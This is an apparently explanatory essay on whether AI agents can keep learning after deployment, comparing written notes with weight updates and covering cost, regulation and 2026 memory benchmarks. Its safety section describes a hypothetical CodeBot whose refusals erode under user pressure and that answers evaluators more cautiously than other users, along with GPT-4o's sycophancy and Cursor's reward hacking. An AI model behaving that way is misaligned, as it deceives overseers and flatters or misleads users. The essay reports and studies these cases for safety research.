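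Ten thousand tokens a day is a pessimistic assumption. That is several thousand words, and few jobs require people to learn that much every day and keep all of it in mind. Most memories could be short pointers to documentation on disk, which takes up no room in the context window until the agent opens it. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

After 50 days or so, the developer releases a better model, which inherits the notes and starts by compressing them. It may be able to write more densely, drop facts it learned in training, or move more into documentation because it is better at looking things up when needed. Together with a longer window, this might make room for another 50 days of notes, and then the next model does the same.

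The successor needs the longer window because, if it halved the inherited 500,000 tokens but had the same window, it would run out of room in 25 days. If windows grow enough to allow 500,000 tokens of new notes between releases, and every successor halves what it inherits, the notes would reach 750,000 tokens at the end of the second period and 875,000 at the end of the third, and would approach one million without passing it. A window of 1.5 million tokens would then always be enough. But by the fifth model, the notes from the first 50 days would have shrunk to about 31,000 tokens. That is a problem if the agent still needs the details, as Claude Code did in Patel's example of the undone optimization, but not if most of those notes have gone out of date.

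Keeping everything would take far more space. A person may read or think the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, or about 44 million tokens in three years, which would fill 44 context windows of a million tokens each.

Full windows are also slow and expensive to use. According to slides from the ASAP Seminar, Llama 8B, a small open model, running on a single H100 chip could produce 10,000 tokens per second with 1,000 tokens of context per user, but only 130 per second with 128,000 tokens, about a 77-fold drop. The figures will differ for larger models on other hardware, but an agent that carries half a million tokens of memories into every task is likely to be expensive, and customers may want shorter notes long before the window is full. Better context management would help. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Context-Folding, which trains an agent to branch off for part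 of a task and then keep only a summary, so that it needs about a tenth as much active context.

A customer could also move their notes to another developer's model, since the notes are plain text. Good notes make an agent more valuable, but they don't necessarily tie the customer to the company that sold it.

### New fields of knowledge

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, thinks this approach has a limit. He focuses on open-ended learning, the kind that lets people create a new science and build on it for generations. An AI that did this purely through its context window would have to keep centuries of new ideas there. Byrnes thinks there is no way that would work, because language models struggle with a large body of interconnected material when their training included nothing like it.

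Subramani and colleagues make a similar point with Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1931. Later discoveries could reach it only through its context window. Given a programming textbook, Talkie might copy the pattern of a simple example, but becoming a good software engineer would take much more. A student who reaches the chapter on databases has practiced the earlier chapters enough to use them without looking back, while Talkie would have to work from the text every time. An agent helping to found a new field today would likewise have to work from written notes on its own discoveries.

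In a comment on Byrnes's essay *You Can't Imitation Learn How to Continual Learn*, a reader suggested that a model could write itself notes, such as a reminder of where to look first the next time it meets a certain kind of bug. Such a reminder works because the model already understands bugs. Byrnes replied that notes aren't adequate for the kind of learning he means, because the truth may lie outside the set of hypotheses the model can consider, however long its context.

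*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that AI may not need to learn the way brains do, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings. But it also says that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating continual learning as mainly a matter of managing context and preventing forgetting. It defines the goal as a model that becomes more competent as the world changes.

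It isn't clear how much unfamiliar material a model can work with in its context window, and models have been getting better at using long windows. In one test, a model has to find the right passage among several near-identical ones in a long text. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 4.6 scored 76% with a million tokens to search, and the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 scored 18%. But finding a passage is much easier than mastering a new science, so the result is weak evidence about Byrnes's case.

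Frequent new models offer another way around the limit. A reader of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* pointed out that people don't build up a science within one lifetime either. Each generation learns what it can and gives the next a better start. If a million copies of a future "Opus 9" each gathered a week of experience, the developer could add it all to the training data for "Opus 10" a month later. Opus 10's weights would then contain the new ideas, even though neither model had changed during deployment.

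Byrnes doubts this would work either. Training a model on its own output doesn't make it smarter, and tends to cause mode collapse, where its answers become narrow and repetitive. Something has to separate the good ideas from the bad ones first. This objection is more serious for some kinds of work than others. When an agent's program passes or fails its tests, or a customer sends back a report, the record contains information that the model didn't produce itself. There is no such information for a new theory that nobody can check yet, which is the case that most concerns Byrnes.

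Developers may already do something like this on a smaller scale. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, guesses that OpenAI trains GPT-5 constantly in the background, partly on what ChatGPT and its coding agent produce, and releases some snapshots as models such as GPT-5.2. He thinks every language model since GPT-3 has been capable of continuous learning, and that developers stop the process at release. New experience can take months to reach users this way. Opus 4.6, for example, came out in February 2026 with training data that ran only to May 2025. Goedecke also notes that he still can't get a version of the coding agent that improves at his own codebase.

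### What most jobs require

The reply to Byrnes is that most employers don't need a new science. A company that uses an agent to answer its phones needs it to know the products, the refund rules and which complaints to pass to a manager. The agent can already hold a conversation, and the local knowledge it lacks fits in a few pages. Notes would fail here only if the company produced facts that the agent must always keep in mind, and did so faster than context windows grow and successor models compress them. The same is true of much bookkeeping, scheduling and routine programming.

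In *Continual Learning*, Hanchen Li sorts cases by what the developer knows about future tasks. An agent that will keep meeting one class of problem only has to adapt to that class, not become a better problem solver in general. A company that updates one model for all users of a product like Cursor or ChatGPT can predict little except that people will keep asking for help with code or daily life. The details of any one task are then mostly useless, and Li thinks updating the weights is probably the best method. This fits a division of labor in which the customer's notes hold local knowledge and the developer's next release brings general skill.

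Byrnes's argument applies most clearly to research that goes well beyond anything in a model's training, but it may also apply to some ordinary businesses. A chip manufacturer can have decades of knowledge about how its machines, chemicals and designs affect one another, little of which is on the public internet. An agent might be able to find any given document and still be unable to reason across all of them as an experienced engineer would, a little like Talkie with a modern textbook.

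Some companies hope to sell weight updates to customers like these. Morris (2025) argues in *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is* that a model can read private documents without learning to use them. One of his examples is that ChatGPT couldn't explain why his speaker pass had failed at a conference entrance, but this is weaker support, since a single note could have supplied the missing fact. The founders of Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to train a team's knowledge directly into a model, so that it knows the company as well as an employee of several years. They have a commercial interest in this view, but the need for their product is easier to see in the chip plant than in the call center.

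Skills that are hard to put into words, like those of Patel's video editor, pose a different problem, which can arise without a new field or a large archive. A model could save examples of good and bad clips instead of rules, and might learn part of the skill from them in context. If a skill takes more examples than the context window can hold, notes won't be enough, even for an ordinary office job.

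AI research is closer to Byrnes's case than most of the work that AI companies sell to customers. A developer could therefore have good reason to keep updating the weights of the agents in its own laboratory, even if its business customers are satisfied with agents that rely on written notes.

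## The view that cost, safety and law favor models that stay fixed

Updating a model's weights after deployment could please customers and still be a bad decision for the developer. The developer has to test the model, keep users from corrupting it, pay for the chips that run it and obey the law, and all of this is easier when the weights stay the same. If fixed weights make this work enough easier, competition will favor fixed models even where buyers would like models that learn.

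Few people argue that cost, safety and law all favor fixed models. The arguments about testing come from safety researchers, who often worry that developers will adopt continual learning anyway. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the pressure toward it as immense.

### A test describes one version of a model

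The Initiative explains the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known software flaws, and follows standard security guidelines in its own code. If its weights are frozen, these findings apply until the developer releases another version. If it learns continually, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

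Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, saying they are professionals testing their own systems. Since people who object usually turn out to be honest, CodeBot gradually refuses less. It may also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer them more cautiously than other users' questions. By then the original report no longer describes CodeBot accurately, even though nobody has attacked the system.

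CodeBot shows how a test result could go out of date, but not how quickly. The Initiative itself thought leading models were still some way from continual learning at scale.

Developers could test a model again after each update, but Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Repeated testing can also make the results less reliable, because a model that learns from every exchange may learn to pass the evaluation without becoming any safer.

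A developer could still run a small test often. Suppose the original CodeBot refuses 99% of a set of 1,000 harmful requests. Chance alone would typically move that score by about 0.3 percentage points, so the developer couldn't detect a real decline of 0.1 points a week from one week to the next. After 26 weeks the decline would reach 2.6 points, which would be easy to see by comparing the model with the original. The developer would have to test a copy with learning switched off to keep the questions out of the training data.

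The Initiative suggests turning such comparisons into a rule. A "drift bound" would limit how far a model could move from the version that evaluators tested, and a model that crossed it would need a new evaluation. Developers could also log what the model learned, or keep its safety behavior in a separate part from the one that learns. If researchers could identify, say, the 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those after every update instead of trying thousands of requests. None of these methods is mature. Chan also suggests cheap classifiers that monitor a model while it works, but doubts that they would be enough on their own.

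### The last step before release

Developers do most of a model's safety training after pre-training. Pre-training data may include instructions for making a weapon, but the training that teaches the model not to repeat them comes later and has the final influence on its weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in the series by Subramani and colleagues, calls this a last-mover advantage, which continual learning would remove. The model's last training would then come from its work for customers, who don't choose jobs for their effect on a model's values. The essay compares this with how work changes people, such as employees who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

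A model's safety training and its job skills share the same weights, so learning a job can weaken the safety training, just as it can erase other abilities. Chan cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened safety training by accident. She also gives an example in which training on a small collection of web text turned GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, back into something like a base model. That conversion was deliberate, but an ordinary customer might supply data similar to the harmless datasets.

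Learning after release would also weaken the protection that some developers get from filtering dangerous material out of pre-training data, because the model could pick that material up later. When a customer pays to fine-tune a model today, the developer can scan the whole dataset first, but a malicious customer could teach a learning agent dangerous material one innocent-looking piece at a time.

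One reply is to make safety training the last step again. The essay suggests giving the model a little character training, which reinforces the values and manner the developer wants, every day before it goes back to work. Chan considers reinforcement learning after pre-training too large and expensive to repeat. The two positions conflict only if a little training can't restore what a day's work has eroded, which experiments would have to test. Continual learning might even help with safety, since a developer who saw an agent behave badly in a new situation could retrain it quickly.

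Freezing the weights solves only part of the testing problem. An agent with months of notes may behave differently than it did on its first day, and evaluators can't easily create months of realistic notes to test it with before release. But people can read notes, filter them and delete the bad ones, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from weights. Safety is therefore a reason to prefer readable notes over changing weights, but a much weaker reason to oppose adaptation in general.

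Subramani and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that companies will sell the public agents whose weights can change without limit and in ways nobody can read, especially if notes are good enough for most office work. Companies might instead use such agents internally, share them with a few trusted partners, and regularly sell tested snapshots that stay fixed while the original keeps learning. The researchers also expect other developers to release unrestricted learners with open weights once the technique is widespread. If those were much more capable than fixed models, commercial developers might feel forced to sell unrestricted learners too. Safety concerns would therefore hold companies back most reliably if learners offered only a modest advantage.

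### What users teach a model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning scores a model's answers using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

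OpenAI's tests of the GPT‑4o update before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

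OpenAI trained and tested the GPT-4o update before releasing it, so the episode is evidence about learning from users' approval, not about weights that change during use. Still, live learning would remove some of what helped OpenAI recover. The company had a single earlier version to go back to. If each customer had a separately trained model, going back would mean discarding what each model had learned from its customer. A customer who rewarded praise would also be the model's only source of feedback, so nothing would dilute the effect. Pooling feedback across customers would dilute it, but whatever the model still learned would affect all of them.

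The episode also gives reason to doubt that customers will punish a developer whose model learns to flatter them. Users in the trial preferred the update, and OpenAI released it partly for that reason. A rival that cared only about ratings might have kept it longer. Competition for approval can favor sycophancy, at least until people notice the bad advice.

OpenAI did not decide to stop learning from users. It promised to give more weight to their long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and offer more personalization. It also kept the memory feature it had expanded that same month, although it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. It had no evidence of a general effect. Cursor has likewise continued to retrain its model on users' reactions despite reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the job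 well. Both companies accepted some risk for a feature they thought customers wanted. But a user can delete an unwanted memory, and Cursor can test new weights before releasing them, so neither case shows that developers would accept the risks of a model that changed without such checks.

### The cost of separate weights

Frozen models are cheap to run partly because many customers can share one copy. To produce each token, a chip must move the model's weights from memory to its processors. For a single user, moving the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic. So the system collects requests from many users into a batch, loads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch.

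A small model with 8 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 16 gigabytes. If 64 customers share the model, the chip reads those 16 gigabytes once to give every customer another token. Giving each customer a separate set of weights would raise the amount read to 1,024 gigabytes. Storing the separate copies would also take 16 chips instead of one, because a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold only four copies and leave some working space. Many of those copies would sit idle because customers don't all work at the same time, whereas a shared copy can serve whoever is active.

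Tomasz Tunguz, a technology investor, expects cost to decide where companies use test-time training. He thinks an agent that learns a company's code could be worth the expense, but that a shared frozen model can answer a one-off customer support question just as well for far less. Training on a passage also takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it, and the customer may have to pay for that training again after each new model release.

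LoRA, the method that trains a small additional set of weights, removes much of the expense of separate copies. A typical layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a large grid of weights W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two narrow grids, B and A:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 128 times fewer. If the same proportion held throughout the 16-gigabyte model, each customer's adapter would take up 125 megabytes, and 64 adapters would take up 8 gigabytes. The shared model and all the adapters would fit on one chip with memory left over. The chip could still compute Wx for the whole batch at once, then add each customer's small correction.

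Adapters save money by restricting what training can change. A narrow adapter can easily teach a model a firm's writing style, but it may be unable to hold years of engineering knowledge. Chan lists LoRA, an adapter method, among the incomplete solutions to continual learning because developers generally use it for a single round of training rather than for successive rounds that build on each other. A company that wanted deep, cumulative learning might need wider adapters or whole separate models, and would lose some or all of the saving.

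Written memory also costs money, because every customer needs a separate KV cache, which grows with the length of the text in the context window. Test-time training can instead compress the history into a fixed number of weights, so memory use doesn't increase as the history grows. Tunguz cites Stanford research on small models in which this made processing up to 2.7 times faster. Frozen weights are therefore cheaper when a company serves many people with short histories, but changing weights could be cheaper for a customer whose agent must constantly draw on a very long history.

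### Rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act covers both AI systems that stay fixed and those that adapt after deployment. *Article 3*, in the text published by the European Commission, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system doesn't have to adapt to qualify. This definition has applied since February 2, 2025.

The stricter rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. For example, a hiring tool might favor graduates of one university. If the employer follows its advice, that university will be overrepresented among the successful employees the tool later learns from, which reinforces the bias. Article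 15 also requires protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. A system that learns from its users gives attackers more opportunities to do this.

*Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". But for systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The developer of the hiring tool could, for instance, plan to retrain it every month on new applications and specify limits on its error rates. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the developer carries out the assessment itself.

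Most of these obligations have yet to take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 15 to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation didn't postpone Article 43 or change that article's exception for learning systems. Article 43 formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, but it has little practical effect until the requirements for high-risk systems apply. Developers also lack detailed guidance. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, counts only one published standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development.

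The exception suits scheduled retraining better than open-ended learning. A developer can describe a monthly update and its tests, but can't know in advance what a model will learn from a particular customer. It might be able to plan for the kind of thing an agent will learn, such as a firm's preferred format for reports, while ruling out changes to how it judges applicants. The Act also regulates changes to the whole AI system, not just its weights, so a hiring agent that learns by keeping notes in a text file could raise the same legal questions as one whose weights change, if the notes affect whom it recommends. These particular provisions apply only to the high-risk categories, and many coding and office agents fall outside them.

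The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how manufacturers can seek approval for future changes to AI software when they first submit the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. A company that sells software for reading lung scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners, test it on a fixed set of images, and release the update only if it misses no more tumors than before. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says an authorized plan can bring improvements to market much sooner, provided the company carries them out exactly as planned.

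Manufacturers have made little use of this freedom so far. In late 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. Patryk Dabek and colleagues later found that most manufacturers of AI devices were not using change control plans, which they called a missed opportunity (described in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Low use could mean that the plans are too much work, or that manufacturers see little profit in frequent updates. If they see little profit, removing the legal obstacles would not be enough to make medical devices adaptive.

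## Do agents with frozen weights improve through memory?

Recall means retrieving something from earlier experience, such as a customer's refund policy, while learning, in the stricter sense, means getting better at tasks that differ from that experience, such as handling a new kind of complaint. Patel and Mowshowitz could both accept that good notes let an agent recall, but they are more likely to disagree about whether a year of notes would help it learn. Several experiments in 2026 measured recall, learning, or both in agents with frozen weights.

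### What a fair test needs

Many tests of agent memory measure whether a system can find a fact from much earlier in a long conversation. An agent could do this perfectly without getting better at its tasks.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents sequences of tasks in which early experience should help later. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, which lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so remembering the price formats helps. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, and the agent has to discard outdated memories. The tasks in a sequence need something in common. Asawa (2026) points out in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that solving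 one competition math problem won't necessarily help with the next.

A strong model can score well without learning anything, so the researchers ran each agent twice, once keeping its experience and once resetting it before every task. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent had achieved:

gain = (score with memory − score with resets) / (maximum score − score with resets)

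An agent that scores 40 out of 100 with resets and 55 with memory has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The agent without memory also needs to be able to look things up. Otherwise, a memory system could get credit for information that an ordinary search would have found. Finally, researchers need to retest earlier tasks, because new notes can make an agent worse at work it used to do well. *PATH-Bench* (2026) includes such retests and compares agents whose previous tasks were mostly helpful with agents whose previous tasks were mostly harmful.

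### Learning from verdicts and corrections

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Spark, a memory system their own company makes. They used the banking tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model, finds the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents, and takes actions that change the bank's database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The agent went through all 97 tasks four times.

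The baseline agent could search all the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. A second version was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and wrote a rule for that situation. If it had failed, it could only record what to avoid, such as recommending a particular credit card to a frequent traveler. A third version also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, so it could record which card to recommend instead. Both learning versions started with an empty memory and could search their rules during later conversations.

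| | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large: average success per attempt | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large: tasks solved that the baseline never solved | – | 5 of 84 | 22 of 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: average success per attempt | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5: tasks solved that the baseline never solved | – | not tested | 28 of 57 |

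For Mistral Large, a model with public weights, corrections raised success to 2.6 times the baseline, and verdicts alone raised it to 1.6 times. The improvement came after the first round. With corrections, the model solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while the baseline stayed roughly flat. Memory did little clear damage to existing abilities. The version with corrections solved 10 of the 13 tasks that the baseline solved at least once, a loss small enough to be chance. But the model's gains were unreliable. After solving a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 83% for Sonnet 5.

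The agent was retested on the same 97 tasks it had learned from, so it may have just stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer varied what it said, so the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. They also let each model read the rules the other had written. Mistral Large scored 28.9% with Sonnet 5's rules, compared with 17.0% with its own, and Sonnet 5 scored 31.4% with Mistral Large's. This supports Mowshowitz's argument that a customer's notes can remain useful after a change of model. It doesn't show that the rules help with new tasks, because both models were tested on the same set.

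The first round gives some evidence of whether memory helps with new tasks. By the last tasks in that round, the agent had stored lessons from most of the others, yet its first-round success was about the same as the baseline's. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own decisive rule. If so, the agent had little chance to apply lessons from one task to another, and the 2.6-fold rise mostly measures how much memory helps when a case recurs.

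That would still be worth a lot to a bank whose customers keep making the same requests. But the bank would need someone to supply the corrections, which accounted for most of the gain. In the experiment, these corrections were always right and arrived immediately. Each version was also run only once.

### New tasks in a familiar environment

An agent may do better on new tasks if the setting stays the same. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments. In one environment, the agent fixed 22 different bugs in the same software library. In another, it repaired faulty queries to one financial database. The paper scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so it couldn't improve by remembering the answer.

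Keeping transcripts of successful past attempts in the context window raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. The agent spent less time rediscovering how each environment worked. In a suite of simulated apps, for instance, it almost stopped looking up documentation. What carried over was largely knowledge of the environment, though this is still more than recall of an old answer. The agent also made 16 attempts at a time and could keep the best, an advantage few deployed agents have.

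Experience also made the agent more likely to submit answers on the financial database without running a query to check them, and its success rate there rose only from 28.5% to 32.7%.

Asawa and colleagues tested larger models on six kinds of work. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history in the context window, had the highest gain, 25.4%. It improved a lot at forecasting furniture sales and identifying which radio channels were in use, but barely improved at poker, fixing software or analyzing medical studies.

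Some agents had the relevant information and misused it. Asawa describes one that decided its sales forecast was too high, lowered it, decided the new forecast was too low, and went back to the original instead of trying a number in between. Another agent, which kept a notepad, wrongly dismissed definitions from an earlier medical study as irrelevant.

Elaborate memory systems often did worse than plain history. Sonnet 4.6's gain fell to 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. With GPT-5.4, ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, had a gain of 8.6% at $63 per run, compared with 20.1% at $18 for plain history. But on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which has slightly revised scores, the memory system Mem0 has a gain of 22.4% with GPT-5.4, compared with 18.9% for plain history. Plain history was practical because the sequences contained only 12 to 120 tasks, but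 it might not be after a year of work.

### When the work changes

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent moves from one kind of work to another. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and used one of three methods to learn from whether each task succeeded. ReasoningBank stored lessons and retrieved the one whose original task looked most similar to the current one. GEPA rewrote a section of the agent's standing instructions. Meta-Harness, the method Chase described for revising an agent's harness, kept a change only if it improved results on the current kind of task.

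The agents worked through four sequences of tasks, each divided into blocks of 50. One sequence moved between three databases, another between two ways of handling customer requests, and a third from simulated science experiments to software tools and then a database. The fourth combined several such changes. After each block, the researchers froze the agent and tested it on separate tasks from every block, including blocks it hadn't reached.

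Most of the agents ended up slightly better than they started. Average accuracy started at 62% and rose by 3.7 percentage points with GEPA, 2.5 with ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness. Agents generally improved by more than this during a block, then lost some of the gain. Of the three, GEPA had both the largest average gain on the work it was doing, 6.2 points, and the largest loss on other work.

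In the first block, customer requests left out necessary details, and the agent had to ask for them. In the second, requests were complete, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA raised accuracy on incomplete requests by 15.5 points, but lost 13 of those points when it rewrote its instructions during the second block. ReasoningBank kept its old lessons but couldn't reliably find the right one, because the two kinds of request were worded similarly. By the end, it retrieved a lesson from the wrong block for 52% of incomplete requests, and its accuracy gain on those requests had fallen from 12.5 points to 4.5.

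Keeping the weights frozen therefore doesn't prevent forgetting. In the combined sequence, GEPA condensed seven sections of advice about databases into a single section less than a third as long, and its improvement on one database disappeared. Lessons from one kind of task can also make an agent worse at another it hasn't started. After the science experiments, GEPA scored 5.5 points lower at using software tools than an agent with no experience.

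In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by limiting where an agent applies each lesson. Their agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-Next, repaired programs from nine families, each with its own kind of bug. After each round of repairs, the model proposed a new instruction of up to 360 characters. The system tested the instruction on other programs from the current and earlier families before accepting it.

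These checks couldn't cover families the agent hadn't met yet. In each of eight runs, the agent first learned an instruction about boundary conditions, such as whether a range includes its last number. Using the instruction everywhere raised the score on boundary tasks by 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it by 0.46 on programs that had to handle missing values. The average score over the run was 0.713, below the 0.775 of an agent that learned nothing. Applying the same instruction only to boundary tasks raised the average to 0.816.

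The researchers then ran 27 more comparisons with the task families in different orders. Agents that kept a separate instruction for each family averaged 0.848, compared with 0.785 for agents that used one instruction for every family and 0.793 for agents that didn't learn. To use the separate instructions, the system had to be told which family each task belonged to. When a trained program had to work that out instead, the average fell to 0.810. Giving the agent the wrong family's instruction was worse than giving it no new instruction.

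The agents in those runs accumulated 63 useful instructions but never improved one. Families they had already learned came up again 17 times, and the system never accepted a replacement instruction. However, the acceptance test was strict, and looser tests produced higher average scores but also accepted some harmful changes.

### Memory and weights on the same tasks

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) directly compared weight updates with notes, using puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver works out a hidden rule that turns one grid of colored squares into another. An agent met 25 puzzles eight times each, with a new grid every time, so it could reuse the rule but not the answer. It lost one point for each wrong answer or worked example, and 16 if it failed. *Continual-ARC* then tested the agent on fresh grids for the same 25 rules and on 100 puzzles with new rules, and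 measured how many fewer points it lost than an agent that kept no memory.

The study also included a simple baseline that saved the worked examples an agent had paid for and showed them again when the puzzle returned. This cut the cost of familiar puzzles by 37% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44% for GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model. Ordinary agent memory did worse, with no measurable saving for Qwen and about 25% for GLM. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness displayed only six notes at a time and chose them without information about which puzzle came next. It displayed the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions.

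Explicitly telling GLM to write, test and store a small program for each puzzle raised its saving to 74%. But none of the agents that relied on notes saved a measurable amount on puzzles with new rules, even though those rules used many of the same basic operations as the old ones.

Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's solutions worked better than giving it notes. The trained Qwen saved 57% on familiar puzzles and 29% on new ones. When GLM instead wrote notes for Qwen, with explicit instructions for both models, Qwen saved 34% on familiar puzzles and nothing measurable on new ones. Some of the benefit of training came from learning to operate the harness, which the untrained Qwen did badly. It solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles inside the harness and 31 without it. After training it solved about 50, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves. This method requires a stronger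 model to learn from, which a developer of the best models wouldn't have.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also compared learning through context with learning through weight updates, but without a stronger teacher, and found that context helped more. Reinforcement learning alone raised the agent's success rate to 37.0%, compared with 49.4% for past transcripts alone. Using both raised it to 51.6%, and the agent went back to checking more of its work.

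The two experiments probably disagree because bugs in one library share facts that a transcript can record, such as where the code for a feature is, while puzzles with new rules share only a way of thinking, which is harder to write down. Harrington and colleagues found a similar division with another small model, Qwen3-8B. Rewriting its instructions was the best way to teach it facts that had changed on Wikipedia, though this made it less accurate on some facts that hadn't changed. The same approach failed when the model had to combine weak signals from years of financial filings to predict stock movements in later years. One method that updated the weights reached about 62% accuracy there, where chance is roughly 50%.

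So memory is a good substitute for learning when a job depends on local facts or on procedures that recur in a recognizable form. That covers much of the office work that Patel's critics have in mind. These experiments give little evidence that notes alone make an agent better at an unfamiliar kind of problem, which is closer to what Patel means by learning.

### Do stronger models use memory better?

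Agents seem to need some minimum level of ability to benefit from memory. With the same explicit instructions in Continual-ARC, GLM saved 74% on familiar puzzles, while Qwen saved nothing measurable from notes it wrote itself. A stronger model may still need instructions on what to store. GPT-6 Luna saved nothing measurable in three harnesses with their ordinary prompts. When Lenton and colleagues prompted it to store more, it made a measurable saving in only one. With the full instructions, it saved between 62% and 72% in all three.

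Above that level, the answer depends on how improvement is measured. In the banking experiment, corrections multiplied Mistral Large's success rate by 2.6 and Sonnet 5's by 1.6. But Sonnet 5 gained more percentage points (14.9 versus 10.6) and closed more of its gap to a perfect score (20% versus 11%). Mistral Large's multiple was higher because its initial success rate was so low.

The results in Continual Learning Bench suggest the opposite, even though its measure also accounts for different starting scores. With plain history, Claude Opus 4.7 had a gain of 19.5%, compared with 25.4% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gain of 6.2%, compared with 16.4% for the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. General ability and skill at using experience don't always rise together, and developers may have to train separately for skill at using experience. In late November 2026, the leaderboard had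 no results for newer models such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

A stronger model may also have less to learn. When Cheng and colleagues repeated their code-repair experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, the model averaged 0.909 without learning and 0.914 with separate instructions for each family, a difference that could be due to chance. Better models will need fewer notes on how to repair programs, but they will still need to learn facts specific to a company, such as which of its tables lists prices in cents.

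## Can weights be updated from use without damage?

Training an agent's weights on its own work might teach it skills that notes don't preserve. It could also cause the network to lose older abilities or learn something its developer never intended, such as how to earn good ratings for poor work. Cursor, which has retrained its coding model on users' reactions, provides the clearest commercial evidence on both risks.

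### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's model, Composer, gets much of its training in simulated coding sessions. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to reproduce the programmer, who gives vague instructions and judges the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a reinforcement learning (RL) method that learns from real users instead. Cursor had first used the method on Tab, its code autocomplete tool.

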